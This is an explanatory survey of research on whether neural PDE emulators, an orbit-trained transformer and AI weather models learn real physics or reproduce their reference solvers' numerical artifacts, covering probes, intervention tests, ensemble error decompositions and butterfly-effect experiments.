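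The table compares the emulator with its solver after one step at other wavelengths. The exact solution keeps 100% of the wave's height at every wavelength. The height-error ratio compares only how much height each method loses. The full-error ratio uses the root-mean-square difference from the exact wave, so it also counts errors in position.

| Relative mode | Height left, solver | Height left, emulator | Height-error ratio | Full-error ratio |
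|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant field) | 100% | 38% | solver has no error | solver has no error |
| 0.05 | 68% | 39% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 (training) | 42% | 42% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 30% | 46% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 56% | 0.55 | 1.4 |

The emulator loses less wave height than its solver on waves shorter than those in training. At mode 0.25, its height error is 0.55 times the solver's. It does worse than the solver on longer waves, with an error ratio of 1.9 at mode 0.05.

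The emulator's good score at mode 0.25 disappears once the error includes the wave's position. In one step, the true wave moves three cells, the emulator moves it about 1.2 and the solver about 0.4. Since this wave is four cells long, the emulator's crests land close to the true wave's troughs, and their extra height makes the total error larger. An emulator that uses data from no further than one cell upstream can't accurately move a wave three cells. Koehler and Thuerey's theory treats errors in height and angle separately, but their experiments with full networks avoid this weakness by using a normalized root-mean-square error, which combines both.

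The emulator makes a worse error on a constant field. Every point has the same value, so the emulator multiplies it by θ0 + θ1, which is 0.38. If u were the concentration of a dye, 62% of the dye would vanish in one step and more than 99% in five. The solver damps waves but conserves the total exactly. The training waves average to zero, so they contain no information about what should happen to a constant. A conservation check takes one run of the emulator on a constant field and needs no reference solver, and here it finds an error that doesn't show up in the height score at mode 0.25.

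Köhler, who wrote the superiority paper with Thuerey under the spelling Koehler, gives a cleaner example for pure diffusion in the 2026 dissertation. The emulator there is

new u_i = u_i + (θ/2)·(u_(i+1) − 2u_i + u_(i−1))

The emulator's three weights add up to 1 for any θ, so it preserves a constant field by construction. Diffusion doesn't move waves, so there is no position error either. In Köhler's example, the correct θ for very long waves is 0.5, but fitting the emulator to an implicit solver at mode 0.15 gives 0.415. At mode 0.3, the exact solution keeps 41% of the wave's height, the solver 60% and the emulator 46%, so the emulator's error is 0.24 times the solver's. At mode 0.05, the emulator's error is about 8 times the solver's, though both are below half a percent of the wave's height. The improvement on short waves is real in this case, and it comes from the emulator's form, which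 happens to suit diffusion better than the implicit solver's form does.

### What decides whether a network copies the artifact

Mohan and colleagues found networks that learned a solver's errors, while Koehler and Thuerey found networks that reduced them. These results are compatible because the outcome depends on what the network can represent and which states the researchers test.

If the two-parameter emulator is trained on an explicit upwind solver instead of an implicit one, it recovers the solver's weights exactly because it can represent the whole artifact. The ratio is therefore 1 at every wavelength. The emulator can't represent the implicit solver, in which each new value depends on every point upstream, so it matches that solver only on the training wave. On other waves, its results differ from the solver's and can be more or less accurate.

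The linear emulator's advantage depends on which wavelengths are in the training data. Koehler and Thuerey tested the emulator on a wave that fits five times into the domain. The ratio was 0.57 after training on the longest wave alone, 0.72 with the four longest waves, 1.00 with the seven longest and 2.30 with the twenty longest. The emulator had an advantage because it had seen little of the solver's behavior on short waves, and it lost that advantage as the training data included more of them.

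Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, tested networks on wavelengths that the training data covered thoroughly. Neural networks tend to learn long waves more easily than short ones, so a network may damp short waves even if its training solver doesn't. To distinguish this effect from copying the solver, Patel trained identical networks on two solvers for the advection equation. Explicit upwind at C = 0.5 damps waves but moves them at the right speed, while Crank–Nicolson keeps their height but moves short waves too slowly. If the networks merely had trouble with short waves, both should damp them. If they copied their solvers, the network trained on upwind should damp the waves and the one trained on Crank–Nicolson should delay them.

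Both networks copied their solvers almost perfectly. On the shorter half of the wavelengths, the convolutional network trained on upwind data kept 39.5% of the wave height on average, the same as the upwind scheme. The network trained on Crank–Nicolson data kept all of the height and reproduced that scheme's delay to three decimals. The difference between the two networks was more than 99.8% of the difference between the two solvers.

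Fourier neural operators gave the same result. They could also fit data from the exact solution almost perfectly, so they had the capacity to learn the true motion and reproduced the solver's artifacts because the training data contained them. Zhang (2026), in *Numerical Neural Operator*, proposes the general hypothesis that networks trained on solver output imitate the solver's numerical scheme. Patel's measurements support this hypothesis for these wavelengths.

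Patel summarizes each result with a coefficient that is 1 if the network's error equals the solver's and 0 if the solver's error is absent. If the network has no other kind of error, the size of this coefficient is also the superiority ratio for that wavelength, so Patel's values of 1.000 mean that the networks did no better than their solvers. Additional training on 25 exact samples brought the coefficient close to 0, but some error remained because the network design also limits accuracy. A network with a coefficient of 0 can therefore still have errors that did not come from the solver.

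So a network that can represent an artifact, and has seen it at the wavelengths under test, will probably copy it. A network is more likely to improve on the solver where the training data don't fully determine what it learns and its design suits the equation. Koehler and Thuerey's advection rollouts don't fit this explanation well, because the networks started from the same kind of wave as in training and still became more accurate than the solver after some steps. Koehler and Thuerey attribute this to errors accumulating more slowly in the networks, but their linear emulators did not readily show the effect, so its cause is less well understood.

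### When the reference contains the artifact

An emulator can score much worse on a benchmark for avoiding an error that the reference solver makes. For example, the upwind solver at C = 0.5 shrinks a wave ten grid cells long to 37% of its original height after 20 steps. If that output is the reference, an emulator that moves the wave correctly has an error of about 170% of the reference wave's height, while one that copies the solver has no error. A researcher who chose between them by benchmark score would reject the emulator that solves the equation correctly.

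The same thing can happen less visibly during development. When researchers use such a score to choose a network's size, its design or when to stop training, they favor the versions that copy the artifact best. They would choose larger networks over Koehler and Thuerey's smaller ones, even though the smaller ones improved most on their solvers.

Köhler recommends that benchmarks publish the program that generates the data instead of a fixed set of files. Users could then train a model on one solver's data and score it against a more accurate solver. Köhler also recommends reporting errors over whole rollouts, since an emulator can be slightly less accurate than its solver after one step but more accurate after ten.

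A better reference helps only if the artifact is larger than the network's own error. In Köhler's experiments, emulators typically had errors of at least about 1%, and the best reached about 0.1%. If the training solver is more accurate than that, the network's other errors will hide the artifact. These experiments also use fairly simple equations on regular grids whose opposite edges join up, where an accurate solver takes little compute. For many practical flows, even the most accurate solver that is feasible to run has substantial errors.

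Patel's comparison partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require the exact solution. It compares the difference between two networks with the difference between the solvers that generated their training data. If the networks differ in the same way as the solvers, at least one network has learned an artifact. Errors that both solvers share would cancel out, so the solvers need to use substantially different numerical methods.

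## Probing for the law behind planetary orbits

Experiments with two solvers measure how accurate a network's output is, but not what rule the network follows. Researchers can also start from a law known to govern the data and test whether the network relies on it. Planetary orbits are a convenient case because physicists have two good ways to predict them.

Johannes Kepler described the shape of an orbit. It is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the planet moves faster when it is closer to the sun. To find the planet's position at a given time, one solves Kepler's equation:

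M = E − e·sin E

M is the share of the orbital period that has passed since the closest approach, written as an angle. The eccentricity e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position on it. With e = 0.5, a quarter of a period after closest approach, M is 1.571 and E is 2.02. The planet's distance from the sun, calculated without using any force, is then 1.22 times the ellipse's semi-major axis (half its length).

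Isaac Newton explained the shape by a force between two masses m1 and m2 at a distance r:

F = G·m1·m2/r²

To predict an orbit this way, one calculates the force on the planet at its current position, updates its velocity, moves it a little and repeats. For one planet and one star, the two methods give the same positions. If planets also attract each other, their orbits are no longer exact ellipses, but Newton's law still holds for every pair of bodies.

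### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, and the data listed the positions of the planets and their star either every week or every six months. The transformer learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

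The simulator left out the pull between planets and produced each orbit by solving Kepler's equation. This adds almost no numerical error, so the missing pull is the simulator's main departure from a real solar system. Vafa and colleagues also rounded the positions by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the sun), each about 2 million kilometers wide. The network treated each bin as a token, a separate symbol like a word in a text.

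The model's predictions on held-out systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. A hundred steps ahead, their mean squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline that repeats the last known position.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether this accuracy came from having learned Newtonian mechanics. Under Newton's laws, an orbit's future depends only on its state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that represents orbits in terms of this state should also use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

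The inductive bias probe turns this into a procedure. Researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, fine-tune the network (train it further) on a few examples, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many invented quantities, starting from the original network each time. They then check whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, rather than scoring each prediction as right or wrong, because a few examples are compatible with many rules.

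When there are finitely many states and each invented quantity is 0 or 1, two measures are enough. *Respecting state* is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and *distinguishing state* is how often two inputs in different states get different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

One of their test problems is small enough to follow by hand. Something moves along a line of positions, starting at position 1, and the network sees only the moves. Vafa compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. Take three sequences of moves:

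| Moves | Final position | Number of right moves |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, left | 2 | 2 |
| right, stay, stay | 2 | 1 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each task randomly labels every position 0 or 1. A learner that tracks position will always give the top two sequences the same label, but will give the top and bottom sequences the same label only about half the time, when their positions happen to share one, so it scores 1 on both measures. A learner that only counts right moves scores 0 on both, because it will always give the top and bottom sequences the same label and will match the top two only by chance. The probe needs both measures because a network that gives every input the same output scores 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing it.

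The state of an orbit is continuous, so Vafa and colleagues measure how far apart the predictions for two inputs are:

I(x_i, x_j) = −average over tasks of [m(x_i) − m(x_j)]²

Here m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for input x. The probe compares the result with that of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the state as the oracle does, inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle will also get similar predictions from the network.

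### No sign of Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples of a linear function of the state. The network did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

However, the oracle received each planet's mass as part of the state, which the network would have had to infer from the orbits. That would have been very hard, because every star in the main data is at least 500 times as heavy as any of its planets, so a planet's mass barely affects the orbits. Vafa and colleagues largely answer this objection with a second network, which they trained on pairs of bodies of more similar mass, with positions measured from the center of mass. This network also did poorly, even though the positions reveal the ratio of the masses, since the heavier body stays closer to the center.

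They also fine-tuned the main network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor, though a nearest-neighbor learner given the true state predicted the forces well from the same kind of sample. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 9,000 two-body systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The search could use addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, which is enough to build Newton's law.

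The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions on all five samples of systems. It returned five different formulas from the network's predictions, none close to the law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m1)) and another was cos(cos(e^m2)). Three of the five didn't contain the distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples were each 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set. Probably no short formula fits those predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. The experiment does show that the fine-tuned network's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

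### Board games and merged states

Vafa and colleagues used the lattice problem (the frog's row of lily pads) and the board game Othello, which both have exact states to test against. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move. In Othello, the top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. The table gives some of their probe scores for a lattice of five positions. Its last column gives the accuracy after a larger round of fine-tuning on a new task, reporting which color has more tiles on the board.

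| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Transformer without game training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with longer memory | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90% |

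Training on Othello did not raise the transformer's probe scores, but it raised its accuracy on the new task from 75% to 96%. That task depends only on the board, so the transformer had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between probe scores and accuracy on new tasks, but do not say whether these are positive or negative. Of the five game-trained networks, the plain RNN has the best score on the ratio they use to combine the two Othello scores, but it had the lowest accuracy on all three of their new tasks. The probe measures how a network extends about a hundred examples, which seems to be a poor predictor of what the same network can do with more examples.

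Vafa and colleagues also looked at what the networks had learned instead of the full state, and found that the networks tend to merge states with the same legal next moves. The three middle positions on the five-position lattice allow the same moves, and different Othello boards can also share the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and every other network also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a network often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This makes sense, since the networks were originally trained only to predict the next move.

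### A reply: the network's design was at fault

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the orbit network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighboring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues checked how well it had done so using a linear readout, also called a linear probe. This is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, with the weights fitted to match some known quantity. The best readout of a bin's coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurry clusters. In smaller experiments on sine waves, they found that the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

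1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must encode the planets' locations somehow, and its map might be in a form that a weighted sum can't read, as they acknowledge. They therefore go too far in arguing that a network without a good map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and still got better forecasts by also training the network to output each planet's angular momentum.

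Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With well-chosen noise, the network beat the best one that used bins at every amount of data they tried.

They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. The table gives the R² of linear readouts for the force and for properties of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

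| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network encodes the quantities in Newton's description more accurately with a short context, and those in Kepler's more accurately with a long one. It also makes better long-range predictions with a long context, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

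The R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds. For a small time step dt, the acceleration of a planet is approximately

(next position − 2·current position + previous position)/dt²

For a circular orbit of radius 1 with their time step of 0.2, this gives 0.997, where the true value is 1. The formula is a weighted sum of three positions, so a network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third has nearly everything a linear readout needs to produce the acceleration, whether or not the network represents force separately.

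Their task was also easier than the original because they fixed the star's pull, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network had no masses to infer. They used only linear readouts, so their results don't show whether the two-position network would pass the inductive bias probe.

### Readable but unused

A successful readout shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can overwrite the information and see whether the output changes.

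Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, intervened on networks that predict the next state of a physical system. They found the direction in the network's internal numbers that encodes a conserved quantity such as energy, replaced its value with the value from a different state, and ran the network for one step. For a pendulum, a linear readout recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. For a system with Newton's inverse-square force, the R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. Position and velocity are enough to determine the next state, so the networks didn't have to use the energy.

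Overwriting can miss information that a network stores in several places, because the other copies stay intact. But Liao and Cao got the same result when they overwrote up to 16 directions at once. They also trained twelve networks on a task with a built-in shortcut. All twelve had a readout R² of 1.00 for the relevant quantity, yet six failed on new conditions.

A more accurate readout can be less useful. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer that has to track probabilities. An ordinary least-squares readout of those probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.00009, while a readout with a penalty on large weights had an error of 0.004, about 40 times as much. But when they changed the network's internal numbers along the directions each readout found, the output followed the change closely only for the readout with the penalty.

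They explain this with the weight that a readout gives to each independent direction:

weight = covariance with the target/(variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, even if the network never uses that direction. Liu and colleagues' formula for their coordinate readout has no penalty, and they did not overwrite the force to test whether their networks use it.

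Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on readouts in another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had. A linear readout from the unchanged network predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on systems outside the training range. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and the layers that changed most had lost information about speed and distance.

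The comparison isn't quite fair because the method and the data changed together. The readout learned from 10,000 varied examples, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the narrow data. Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is also shaky. The best formula from their symbolic regression was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and under a simpler candidate from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gravity increases with distance.

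Internò and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues can both be right. The network may hold a fair amount of information about force and still fail to use it when it learns a new task from a few examples. That failure matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune the network, whatever a readout shows. But if the goal is only to find out what the network learned from the simulator, fine-tuning can miss information that the network holds.

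### A failed probe is not evidence of artifacts

The orbit network failed a test for Newton's law, but a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses could fail the same test. Kepler's description is exactly right for every orbit in the training data, so the failure alone doesn't show that the network learned quirks of its simulator.

The two descriptions contain the same information. If the star's mass is known, the size, shape and direction of the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. The choice of description would make no difference in the version of the probe for finitely many states, which depends only on whether two inputs share a state. But the tasks in the orbit version are linear functions of position, velocity and mass, so a learner that extrapolates smoothly in terms of ellipses would get many of them wrong without having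 learned anything false. This may explain part of the network's poor result, though Vafa and colleagues did not test for it.

A network can also learn the right law but apply it to a wrong estimate of the physical system. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) argues that video models may produce unrealistic videos because they estimate the scene incorrectly, not because they lack the law. In the orbit experiments, a network that estimated a star's mass incorrectly would predict the wrong force even if it had learned the inverse-square law.

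All of these tests require someone to propose a law first, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. Researchers can propose Kepler's laws as easily as Newton's. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) compared the frequencies in a network's internal signals with the sizes of the orbits it had trained on. Under Kepler's third law, frequency is proportional to the semi-major axis raised to the power −1.5, and the fitted power was −1.4991. The match is close, but any network that accurately reproduces the length of each planet's year has to get this relation right.

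A probe can show whether a model learned an artifact only if researchers test the artifact as a rival law. For an emulator trained on upwind data, the rival would be the equation with false diffusion included. For the orbit network, it would be a solar system in which planets don't attract each other. The simulation left out that attraction, so Newton's and Kepler's descriptions both fit its orbits perfectly, and the data would contain no evidence of it even for a network that had learned the star's pull exactly.

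## Comparing how a model and its reference respond to small changes

Probing a network for a law requires someone to propose the law first. Researchers with a trusted solver can skip that step. They change the starting state slightly, run both the model and the solver from the changed state, and compare how the disturbance develops in each.

A model can forecast well and still respond wrongly to a small change. Suppose the training data come from a house whose two rooms always have the same temperature, and each room's temperature falls by a tenth every hour. One model predicts room A's next temperature as 0.9 times its current one, and another predicts it as 0.9 times room B's. Both predict held-out data perfectly. If someone warms room A alone by 1 degree, the first model correctly predicts that room A will be 0.9 degrees warmer an hour later than it would otherwise have been, while the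 second predicts no effect.

### Where rollout error comes from

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, ran this kind of test on two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow, in which a steady force pushes a fluid in a sine-wave pattern on a square whose opposite edges join up. The flow is chaotic, so nearby starting states soon lead to different flows. Direct numerical simulation (DNS), which solves the fluid equations without a turbulence closure, supplied both the training data and the reference. Li and colleagues trained the networks on 416 runs and tested them on 48 other cases. For each test case, they generated 256 slight variations of the starting state, then ran this ensemble with DNS and with each network.

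They also split each network's rollout error into parts. At every step, they run the reference for one step from the network's current state. Write x for the reference's state, y for the network's state and F for one step of the reference. Then

next y − next x = [next y − F(y)] + [F(y) − F(x)]

The first bracket is the new local error, r, which the network adds in this step. The second is the propagated error, h, which is what the reference's dynamics make of the error that was already there. If e is the current error, the squared error changes by

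(‖h‖² − ‖e‖²) + ‖r‖² + 2⟨h, r⟩

The first term is how much the old error grows or shrinks, and the second is the new local error. The third is an interaction, which is negative when the new error partly cancels the old one. Since a rollout starts with no error, the totals of the three terms over all steps add up to the squared error at the end.

Suppose the error is a single number, currently 1. The reference's dynamics shrink it to 0.6, and the network adds a local error of 0.3, for a new error of 0.9. The squared error changes by −0.64 + 0.09 + 0.36 = −0.19, so it falls even though the network made a sizable mistake.

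The table gives the three totals after 20 steps for four of the networks. PDE-Refiner corrects its prediction in several passes, and AFNO is a variant of the Fourier neural operator (FNO).

| Network | Squared error | Growth of old error | New local error | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| U-Net | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
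| AFNO | 0.907 | 0.584 | 0.162 | 0.161 |

The FNO made about six times as much local error as the U-Net but ended with less than a quarter of the U-Net's total error, because the FNO's earlier errors hardly grew. Viscosity may partly explain this. With the experiment's settings, viscosity alone reduces an error with 30 waves across the domain to 17% of its height in one network step, but leaves 97% of an error with 4 waves. A network that makes its mistakes in short waves can make many of them without much effect on its score.

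The FNO had the lowest rollout error of all the networks over the first 100 steps, but some of its runs blew up after step 140 in 3 of the 48 test cases. In the worst of these, 50 of the 256 runs blew up. Between steps 60 and 100, before they blew up, those 50 runs had almost the same rollout error as the stable ones, but their local error was consistently higher.

Some training methods lower the rollout error by making a network less sensitive to its starting state. DPOT, a pretrained network, learns to map noisy states to clean next states. Compared with a version trained without the noise, it had lower rollout error but pulled the ensemble members too close together. This is expected, because the training teaches the network to give nearby states the same future even though their futures differ in a chaotic flow.

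### Spread, direction and extreme events

Li and colleagues also compared the shape of each ensemble with the reference's. The spread measures how far apart the runs are. They then find the few spatial patterns that account for at least 90% of the variation between runs, and calculate how much the network's patterns overlap with the reference's. An overlap of 1 means the same patterns and 0 means entirely different ones. With one pattern each, the overlap would be the squared cosine of the angle between them. These are typical values for steps 50 to 90:

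| Network | Squared error | Spread relative to DNS | Overlap with DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| PDE-Refiner | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| U-Net | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| AFNO | 3.54 | 1.30 | 0.03 |

The U-Net's spread is within 5% of the correct value, but its runs separate in almost completely different patterns from the reference runs. A coarser DNS and random subsets of a larger DNS ensemble both matched the reference patterns much better, so neither grid resolution nor the number of runs explains the mismatch.

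The extreme events were wrong in a similar way. An event is a patch of intense spin covering at least 0.5% of the domain, which occurs about 3.6% of the time in the reference. A version of the U-Net that takes only one past state as input matched the overall frequency to within 0.42% of the true value. But it predicted too many events in some cases and at some times, and too few in others. Averaged separately, the excess was 41.3% of the true frequency and the deficit was 40.9%. For DNS on a grid half as fine, both were 7.35%.

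In one case, some of the reference's runs had a lasting event and the others did not. Ten of eleven network configurations predicted no events in the runs that had one. The eleventh predicted all of them, but also predicted events 70% of the time in the runs that had none.

These results are weaker evidence of wrong dynamics than the error split. By steps 50 to 90, each network's ensemble surrounds a different flow from the reference's, and different flows pull nearby states apart in different patterns. In the table, the overlap falls as the squared error rises, so much of the mismatch may come from accumulated error. The missed events are weaker evidence for a similar reason: tiny differences at the start decide whether an event occurs, and the networks' own errors soon become much larger than those differences. The error split avoids this problem because it always runs the network and the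 reference from the same state. Restarting the reference's ensemble from the network's states could test the patterns in the same way.

### Disturbing a weather model

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, brought such tests to Pangu-Weather, a network trained on ERA5. They started from average seasonal weather, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network would change this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

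next state = N(state) − [N(average) − average]

In the Pangu-Weather experiments, the state stays the same from one model step to the next unless it is disturbed, so anything that develops comes from the disturbance. The effects of a local disturbance spread outward at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it.

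In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam lowered the pressure surface over part of the North Pacific without adding a matching wind. The air began to flow toward the low, reaching about 5 meters per second after one hour and 10 after three. The earth's rotation turned it to the right, and after six hours it was blowing nearly parallel to the contours, as it does around real lows. In another experiment, weak lows in the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if their initial pressure drop exceeded about 5 hectopascals. With all the water vapor removed, a strong low decayed.

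They judged these results by eye against known theory and observations, without running the same experiments in a physics-based model. Such agreement is good evidence that Pangu-Weather does more than replay familiar weather maps. However, air turns to the right in the Northern Hemisphere both in the atmosphere and in the ECMWF forecast model behind ERA5, so we can't tell from this test which of them the network learned from. The same is true of a later ocean test in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), which placed patches of swell on a calm sea and checked how a network moved them.

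Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested four models with a much larger disturbance. They let each model run freely for 30 days, by which time its forecast no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the model's temperatures every six hours with those from a reanalysis and checked whether the winds and other variables improved. In a model with the right physics, correcting the temperatures should also improve the winds, because horizontal temperature differences largely determine how wind changes with height, at least outside the tropics. They ran similar experiments with winds.

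Diggikar and colleagues' summary score for the effect on the other variables was 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet and 20.5% for GraphCast. GraphCast's winds degraded badly when it received correct temperatures at all 37 levels, and recovered when they left out the top 11 levels. It is worrying that correct temperatures made the winds worse, although abruptly replacing one variable can disrupt a conventional model too.

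The corrections came from the same reanalysis that each model had trained on, ERA5 for three of them and NASA's MERRA-2 for Prithvi WxC. A model could therefore do well by reproducing the relationship between temperature and wind in that dataset. Diggikar and colleagues planned a check with data from another source but did not report its results.

### The missing butterfly effect

In conventional weather models, tiny disturbances grow very rapidly in rain clouds and then spread to larger scales. This butterfly effect limits forecasts to about two weeks, however accurate the starting data. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models against ICON, a conventional German model. The runs started from states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather data. In ICON's most detailed version, the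 variance of the winds across runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

Disturbances in Pangu-Weather and Aurora grew from the start at the slow rate typical of large errors, doubling about once a day, and never showed this rapid growth. At a constant rate, halving the starting error always adds a day of useful forecast, so weather in these models would be predictable indefinitely, whereas ICON's forecasts stop improving at 12 to 13 days.

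GraphCast looked much better, with rapid early growth and a limit of about 15 days. But in ICON the disturbances grew where it was raining, while in GraphCast they were distributed fairly evenly over the map. Selz and Craig traced GraphCast's disturbances to numerical noise, probably from rounding errors on graphics processors. On an ordinary processor, GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five, and two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their rapid growth. A researcher who compared only growth rates would have wrongly concluded that these models had learned the physics behind that growth.

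Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks on the output of PlaSim, a climate model that shows the butterfly effect. The networks did not show it, so its absence is not a simulator artifact. Selz and Craig suspect that the cause is errors in reanalyses, which are far larger than the disturbances in their test. This can't be the whole explanation, since PlaSim's output contains no such errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to coarse-graining, meaning that the training data leave out small, fast processes.

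They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained six pairs of forecasting and time-reversed networks with the same design and loss but different amounts of detail in the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables at every solver step, small changes grew explosively, much as they do in the real system, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

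Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps show the same trade-off. The 1-hour version shows growth closer to ICON's but is skillful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Some of that growth may be unphysical, because it does not clearly follow the rain and produces small-scale variation that ERA5 hardly contains. The Lorenz 96 experiment is better evidence because only the data changed.

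Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a numerical model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that AI models may be solving physical equations other than the conventional ones. This is a fair point about forecasting large-scale weather, where leaving out the fast processes evidently helps, but it is less convincing when the model is used to study how far ahead weather is predictable.

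### Energy spectra and blurring

An energy spectrum is a simpler check that doesn't require disturbing anything. Researchers break the wind field into waves of different lengths and calculate the kinetic energy at each length. The result should match aircraft measurements, in which halving the wavelength cuts the energy to about an eighth at large scales but only to about a third below several hundred kilometers.

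Many AI models have too little energy at short wavelengths, so their maps look blurred. The upwind solver's false damping has the same effect, but blurring can also come from the squared-error loss used in training. Suppose a wave's height is certain, but its crest is equally likely to be 60 degrees ahead of or behind its expected position. The average of the two possible waves has half the height and a quarter of the energy. For a wave of height 1, this average has an expected squared error of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for a full-height wave at the expected position. A network trained to minimize squared error will therefore learn to flatten waves whose positions it can't predict, even if its data are perfect measurements of the atmosphere.

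Changing the loss while keeping the data shows which of the two causes the blurring. Subich and colleagues did this with GraphCast in a 2025 experiment, described by Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*. The finest scale at which GraphCast had realistic detail improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometers, so most of its blurring must have come from the loss. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the effective resolution of AI* that blurring also inflates a model's score, because a sharp feature in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it is and one where it should be.

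The simulator can still be responsible for part of the missing energy. At scales below 400 kilometers, ECMWF's forecast model has less energy than the most detailed version of ICON. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a coarser grid, so it probably lacks energy there too. Comparing the network with ERA5, and then ERA5 with aircraft measurements, can separate the two causes. Conservation checks need the same care because ERA5, in its most commonly used form, does not strictly conserve mass or energy (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025, *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*).

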